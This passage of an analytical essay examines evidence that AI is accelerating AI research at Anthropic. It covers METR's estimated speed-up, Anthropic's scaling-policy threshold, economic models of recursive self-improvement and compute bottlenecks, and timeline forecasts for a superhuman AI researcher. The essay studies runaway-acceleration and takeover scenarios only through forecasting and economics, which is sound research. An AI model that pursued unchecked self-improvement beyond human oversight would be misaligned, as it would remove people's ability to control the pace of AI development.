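A new, larger kind of model could also raise the scores all at once. If only publicly released models count, one can argue that Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos Preview and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. A jump combined with a smaller acceleration is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found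 that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview raised the multiple to 1.69. These are visual fits to a few points with large error bars, but they show that the published data don't require a doubling of the slope.

Human researchers are another possible cause. Anthropic has been hiring, and dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned this, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher found a non-AI explanation more convincing than AI, but the report identifies it only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

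The most serious alternative explanation may be that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued after METR's report that the two companies had each sped up once, by about the same factor. On the public ECI, the slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed about constant. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't change this way in 2024, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI agents had added a second doubling on top of the first, the leading models should by now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may have learned to train reasoning models on a large scale a year or so after OpenAI did.

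METR accepts part of this, saying that factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted. METR credits AI, but its reasons are in the redacted evidence. OpenAI's experience shows that a faster pace can last for at least a year without much help from agents, so Anthropic's sustained pace is, by itself, weak evidence that AI is responsible.

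METR's estimate for all developers is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic was only catching up. If it had been, the best models in the industry would still be improving at the old pace, but METR found them improving 1.4 times as fast. Part of that increase could come from Anthropic now leading the industry. Its models were already improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up, and nostalgebraist observes that they still are.

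OpenAI could provide a useful comparison, because its researchers also rely heavily on agents. Its line should have bent again in 2026 if agents caused the bend in Anthropic's, but stayed straight if Anthropic was catching up. OpenAI's November report included an index of its own models, the OpenAI ECI. The comparison is fair only if the two companies' benchmarks are similar, and each company chooses its own.

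The supply of benchmarks can also affect the line. People write new tests when the old ones become too easy, and companies train their models to do well on the new ones. dprkay suggests this could make scores rise in a straighter line than the underlying abilities do. Tests that match what a company is working on would instead make its line steeper.

### Skills that are hard to score

All of these indices favor tasks with answers that a computer can check. These are also the easiest tasks to train models on, because companies can reward correct answers. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to other work. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks for the same reason, but some headlines omitted this condition. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026)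 reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR tried to include other kinds of work in its next update, on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, they extended METR's time-horizon tests with more open-ended tasks and with tasks that would take people far longer. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, because timing people, as METR did for the original tasks, gets expensive when a single attempt takes weeks.

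Two of the new tasks required judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, which is part of METR's job. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the essay on the production-progress paradox, welcomed these evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

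These results matter for interpreting a slope ratio of 2. AI research includes much work that a computer can score, such as making a training run faster. It also includes choosing what to try next, and it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. If a company's models began improving twice as fast at the first kind of work, with little change in the second, the company could honestly report a ratio close to 2. How much its research sped up overall would depend on how often the second kind of work delayed the first.

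### Anthropic's threshold

The size and cause of the bend have practical consequences, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy attaches a threshold to them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version that took effect in July. AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
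2. This is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already met it.

Whether Cotra is right depends partly on how one reads the conditions. The first compares the present rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI began to help, whereas METR compared it with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 10% above that average, METR's main estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.7. But Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and its researchers have seen models that the public hasn't.

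The second condition is easier to satisfy than the April version. In April, Anthropic explained that it cared about the part of the acceleration that AI had caused, "not the aggregate pace of a lab". A doubling of which AI caused 80% would fall short of that standard, because AI's multiplier would be only 1.7. The July wording, as Cotra summarizes it, requires that the overall pace double and that AI plausibly be the reason. An 80% share probably meets that, though it's not entirely clear from the wording how large the share has to be.

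Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable but not certain. With a main estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, we can't tell whether Anthropic is above or below 2. Anthropic also wrote in April that it wanted the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration became extreme. If that is the threshold's purpose, waiting until the lower end of the interval passes 2 would defeat it.

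METR reached a similar view about an earlier date, July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the models as of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The official estimates have also been rising slowly. Mowshowitz cites system cards for two of Anthropic's newer models, one putting the acceleration at about 1.7 and the other at 1.5 or more. The unreleased models account for the rise from 1.7 to METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

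Cotra also works backwards from a doubled pace of progress to estimate the uplift researchers must be getting. A formula much like Greenblatt's, but with an exponent of 0.5 on labor, gives a factor of four to nine. Allowing for easy ideas running out sooner raises it to roughly 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

That is far above the uplift of 1.5 to 3 that seemed reasonable for early to mid-2026. Better models since then could explain some of the gap, but another part comes from crediting AI with the whole doubling. If AI caused only 80% of the doubling, the multiplier is 1.7, and the uplift required by Greenblatt's formula falls to about 3.5, before allowing for ideas running out.

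## How forecasts use a measured speed-up

METR's estimates imply that in October 2026 AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. To turn that AI progress multiplier into a forecast, we also need to know how much it grows as AI becomes more capable, and how much progress further research brings as the easier ideas run out.

Suppose some future capability is eight years away at the pace from before AI helped with research. A steady multiplier of 2 gives two years' progress per calendar year, so the capability arrives in four years. Progress is faster than before, but its rate is constant. A runaway requires the multiplier to keep growing. If it started at 2 and doubled with every two years' worth of progress, the same capability would arrive in about 16 months.

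Cotra points out that keeping the multiplier steady takes more and more help from AI. Before AI contributed much, companies hired more people and bought more computers as new ideas became harder to find. At twice the pace, the easy ideas run out twice as fast but the workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to make up the difference to keep the multiplier at 2.

### The feedback condition

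The simplest case is one where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much work those computers can do with it, and let R be all the research accumulated so far. Then

A = R^r,

where r is the return to research. Doubling accumulated research multiplies A by 2^r.

Since AI does the research, a higher A means proportionally more research each month, so the amount added to R per month is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of R is therefore proportional to A ÷ R. The growth rate of A is r times that, and because R = A^(1/r), it is proportional to

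A ÷ A^(1/r) = A^((r − 1)/r).

Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^((r − 1)/r). At r = 1.2 this factor is about 1.12, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. At r = 0.7 the factor is about 0.74, so each doubling takes 35% longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
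|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 7 years | 27 years |
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after about four and a half years. Real software would hit some limit first, but it might improve enormously before then.

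People still do much of the research today, so doubling A doesn't double research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the condition to this case, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Acceleration sustains itself, without faster growth in people or computers, only if

r × (proportional gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software growth) > 1.

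They take r to be about 1. A unit of software growth is an improvement by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate adds 6.5 ECI points. Each ECI point therefore has to add at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

For comparison, they took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The 9% is probably too high, since people overestimate their uplift and researchers' work is only part of research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it would be 5%.

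But this is an average over a period when AI was rapidly becoming more useful. If uplift rose from 1 to 1.3 over the first eight points and from 1.3 to 4 over the last eight, the gain per point rose from 3% to 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Estimates of r

The best data on r come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converted the playing strength Stockfish gained from each update into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. It measured research by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so values from roughly 0.5 to 1.1 fit the data.

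The median estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. These estimates are much weaker evidence, because Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for each field and measured research by counting authors. Its estimate for the whole US economy was about 0.25, so returns to research do seem unusually high in software.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and again got ranges on both sides of 1. They warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

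Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 comes from a simpler calculation. If progress has been steady, r is the log growth of software efficiency divided by the log growth of research effort. They assume that each triples every year, which gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. But they also cite two other estimates of efficiency growth: tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1, and only 1.5-fold for small models, which would make it 0.37. If r were 2.1, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% a point, and the 9% estimate would already exceed it. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the calibration as "very loose".

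More elaborate models have the same weakness. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). A reader objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they are. From this evidence, an r between about 0.5 and 2 seems plausible, and that range is consistent with either a runaway or a slowdown.

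### Fixed computing and slow experiments

The simplest model also assumes that research depends only on thought. If progress scales with researchers' work to the power of 0.55, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, the pace of research is proportional to A^0.55 instead of A. Progress then accelerates only if 0.55 × r is above 1, so r must be above about 1.8. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 22% longer than the one before, instead of 11% less time.

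That may be too pessimistic, because better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a company can learn the same thing from a training run half the size, it can run twice as many on the same computers. Epoch AI cautions that this may not happen, for example if researchers have to test new ideas at full scale. Companies also keep buying computers, and better AI brings in revenue to pay for them, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower.

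Forecasts also depend on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two models they fitted gave conflicting answers.

Some experiments take a fixed amount of time however good the researchers are. In the table, the tenth doubling at r = 1.2 takes two months, which would be impossible if each doubling depended on a three-month training run.

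AI may also speed up only some parts of model development. This would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which for a while would look just like the start of runaway growth. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls to 55% of what it was, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Making that process another ten times as efficient would raise the total gain only to about 2 times.

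### Using the wrong number

Many published figures look like multipliers but measure something else. The table uses the earlier example of a capability eight years away at the old pace and shows what happens if a forecaster treats each figure as the AI progress multiplier.

| Figure used as the multiplier | Arrival if it stays constant | Arrival if it doubles with every two years' worth of progress |
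|---|---|---|
| 8 (growth in code per engineer) | 1 year | 4 months |
| 2.8 (Kwa's value uplift for researchers) | 2.9 years | 12 months |
| 1.7 (AI progress multiplier) | 4.7 years | 19 months |

Only the last row uses the right kind of number. A forecast based on the code figure has the capability arriving almost five times too soon, even if every line of code was useful.

The opposite mistake is to read 1.7 as the multiplier on researchers' productivity. By Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 1.7 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and the capability would take six and a half years to develop.

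Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, considered two estimates of uplift in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring of 2026. He rejected the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and used Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6 instead. That estimate implied progress only 1.2 times as fast as without AI, a rate that was still about two years from takeoff in the AI Futures Project's default model. Todd added that if the staff were right, an intelligence explosion could come much sooner.

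### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened only slightly. At the time, even the most aggressive version of its model, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November.

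Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It started from the multiplier of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They then estimated when a company will have a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point where it would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They extended several trends:

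| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste (its judgment about what to try) keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | late 2027 |
| The extra uplift from each ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
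| The group's full model, using only runs with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

For the last row, they kept the model's assumptions and discarded every simulated run that didn't match METR's figure. In the remaining runs, AI had usually matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation then sped up progress. When they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly in these runs than in most of the others.

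After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Most depend on Anthropic's data, and those that use reported uplift are subject to its biases. The full model deserves the least weight. If a multiplier of 1.7 was very unlikely under the model, the few runs that match it may do so for the wrong reasons, and the poor fit is also evidence that the model is wrong. The group looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

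The forecast also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If the total acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the multiplier would be only about 1.2. The group used that same figure for May, so AI's contribution might hardly have grown since then.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra, writing a day after METR's report, started from the estimate that doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of about 10. The uplift has to be that large partly because better software provides only some of the progress, and larger training runs provide the rest. If training runs don't grow any faster, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If larger runs provide a third of progress, software has to improve (2 − ⅓) ÷ ⅔ = 2.5 times as fast, and if they provide half, 3 times as fast.

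An uplift of 10 is much better than ten times the staff, because a team ten times as large rarely gets ten times as much done. Cotra compares this uplift to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside.

If researchers now do in about a month what used to take them a year, better models should soon let them work even faster and build the next models sooner. Cotra finds that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

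It is harder to tell whether the speed-up compounds. Under Cotra's assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, another tenfold rise in uplift would multiply the speed of software progress by only about 3.2, and researchers would also use up ideas about 3.2 times as fast. If AI caused the doubling, the backward calculation suggests that AI is already helping a great deal, but it doesn't show that r is high enough for that help to keep growing.

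### The case for slower progress

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is less bullish than the AI Futures Project, although the group used one of Davidson's toy models to support a 2027 date. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report made Davidson much more confident in the first link but only slightly more confident in the second.

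A doubling doesn't test the most plausible kind of bottleneck. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so extra labor clearly helps. But computing power might still cap progress at several times today's pace, and nobody would have noticed yet. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident, and Davidson counts this as weak evidence against one.

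Davidson also argues against people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If research effort didn't grow much faster, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, so the return to research is higher than we thought. That would make a future feedback loop stronger. The argument is weaker if the cause was a single good idea, such as Anthropic learning to train reasoning models at scale, because such an idea can raise the pace without making the next one easier to find.

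Other researchers doubt that better algorithms alone can sustain runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and co-authors that many algorithmic improvements mainly help larger models. If computing power stopped growing, AI could keep inventing better algorithms but lack training runs large enough to benefit from them. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, some of which, such as filtering out bad text, gives only a one-time boost. Basil Halperin worries that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for ever more AI research.

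Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the essay on the production-progress paradox, would look for a different kind of evidence. In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra asks him about a world where AI companies defer to their systems in many areas, letting them lead teams and move large sums of money. Narayanan replies that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. A capability index can't provide that evidence, because a model can get much better at well-specified tasks before anyone trusts it to run a team.

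Of these objections, the ones about computing power and judgment seem the strongest. Both imply that the acceleration will level off even if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic. Whitfill and Cunningham consider many such reasons why the acceleration might fizzle, but they find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

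Forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

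| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

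The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a problem on the level of the Millennium problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Not every forecast was too slow. Todd correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now, but may have been too optimistic about revenue. *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, though many readers considered it extreme. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

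Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by August. In December 2025 it was "around 2030", as The Independent reported. The November 2026 forecast of 2027 is for a somewhat different milestone, but it reverses most of that delay. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but a date that has moved by years in both directions within two years could easily move again.

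The record gives some reason to take short forecasts seriously, but less than the number of misses suggests. The benchmark scores all rose during the same 18 months, partly for the same reasons, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones.

Todd's main explanation is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Forecasters must now make a similar judgment about whether Anthropic's faster pace will last. The multiplier needs only to stay about where it is for that pace to continue, but it must keep growing for superintelligence to arrive within a year. None of the forecasts in the table tested whether a multiplier would keep growing.
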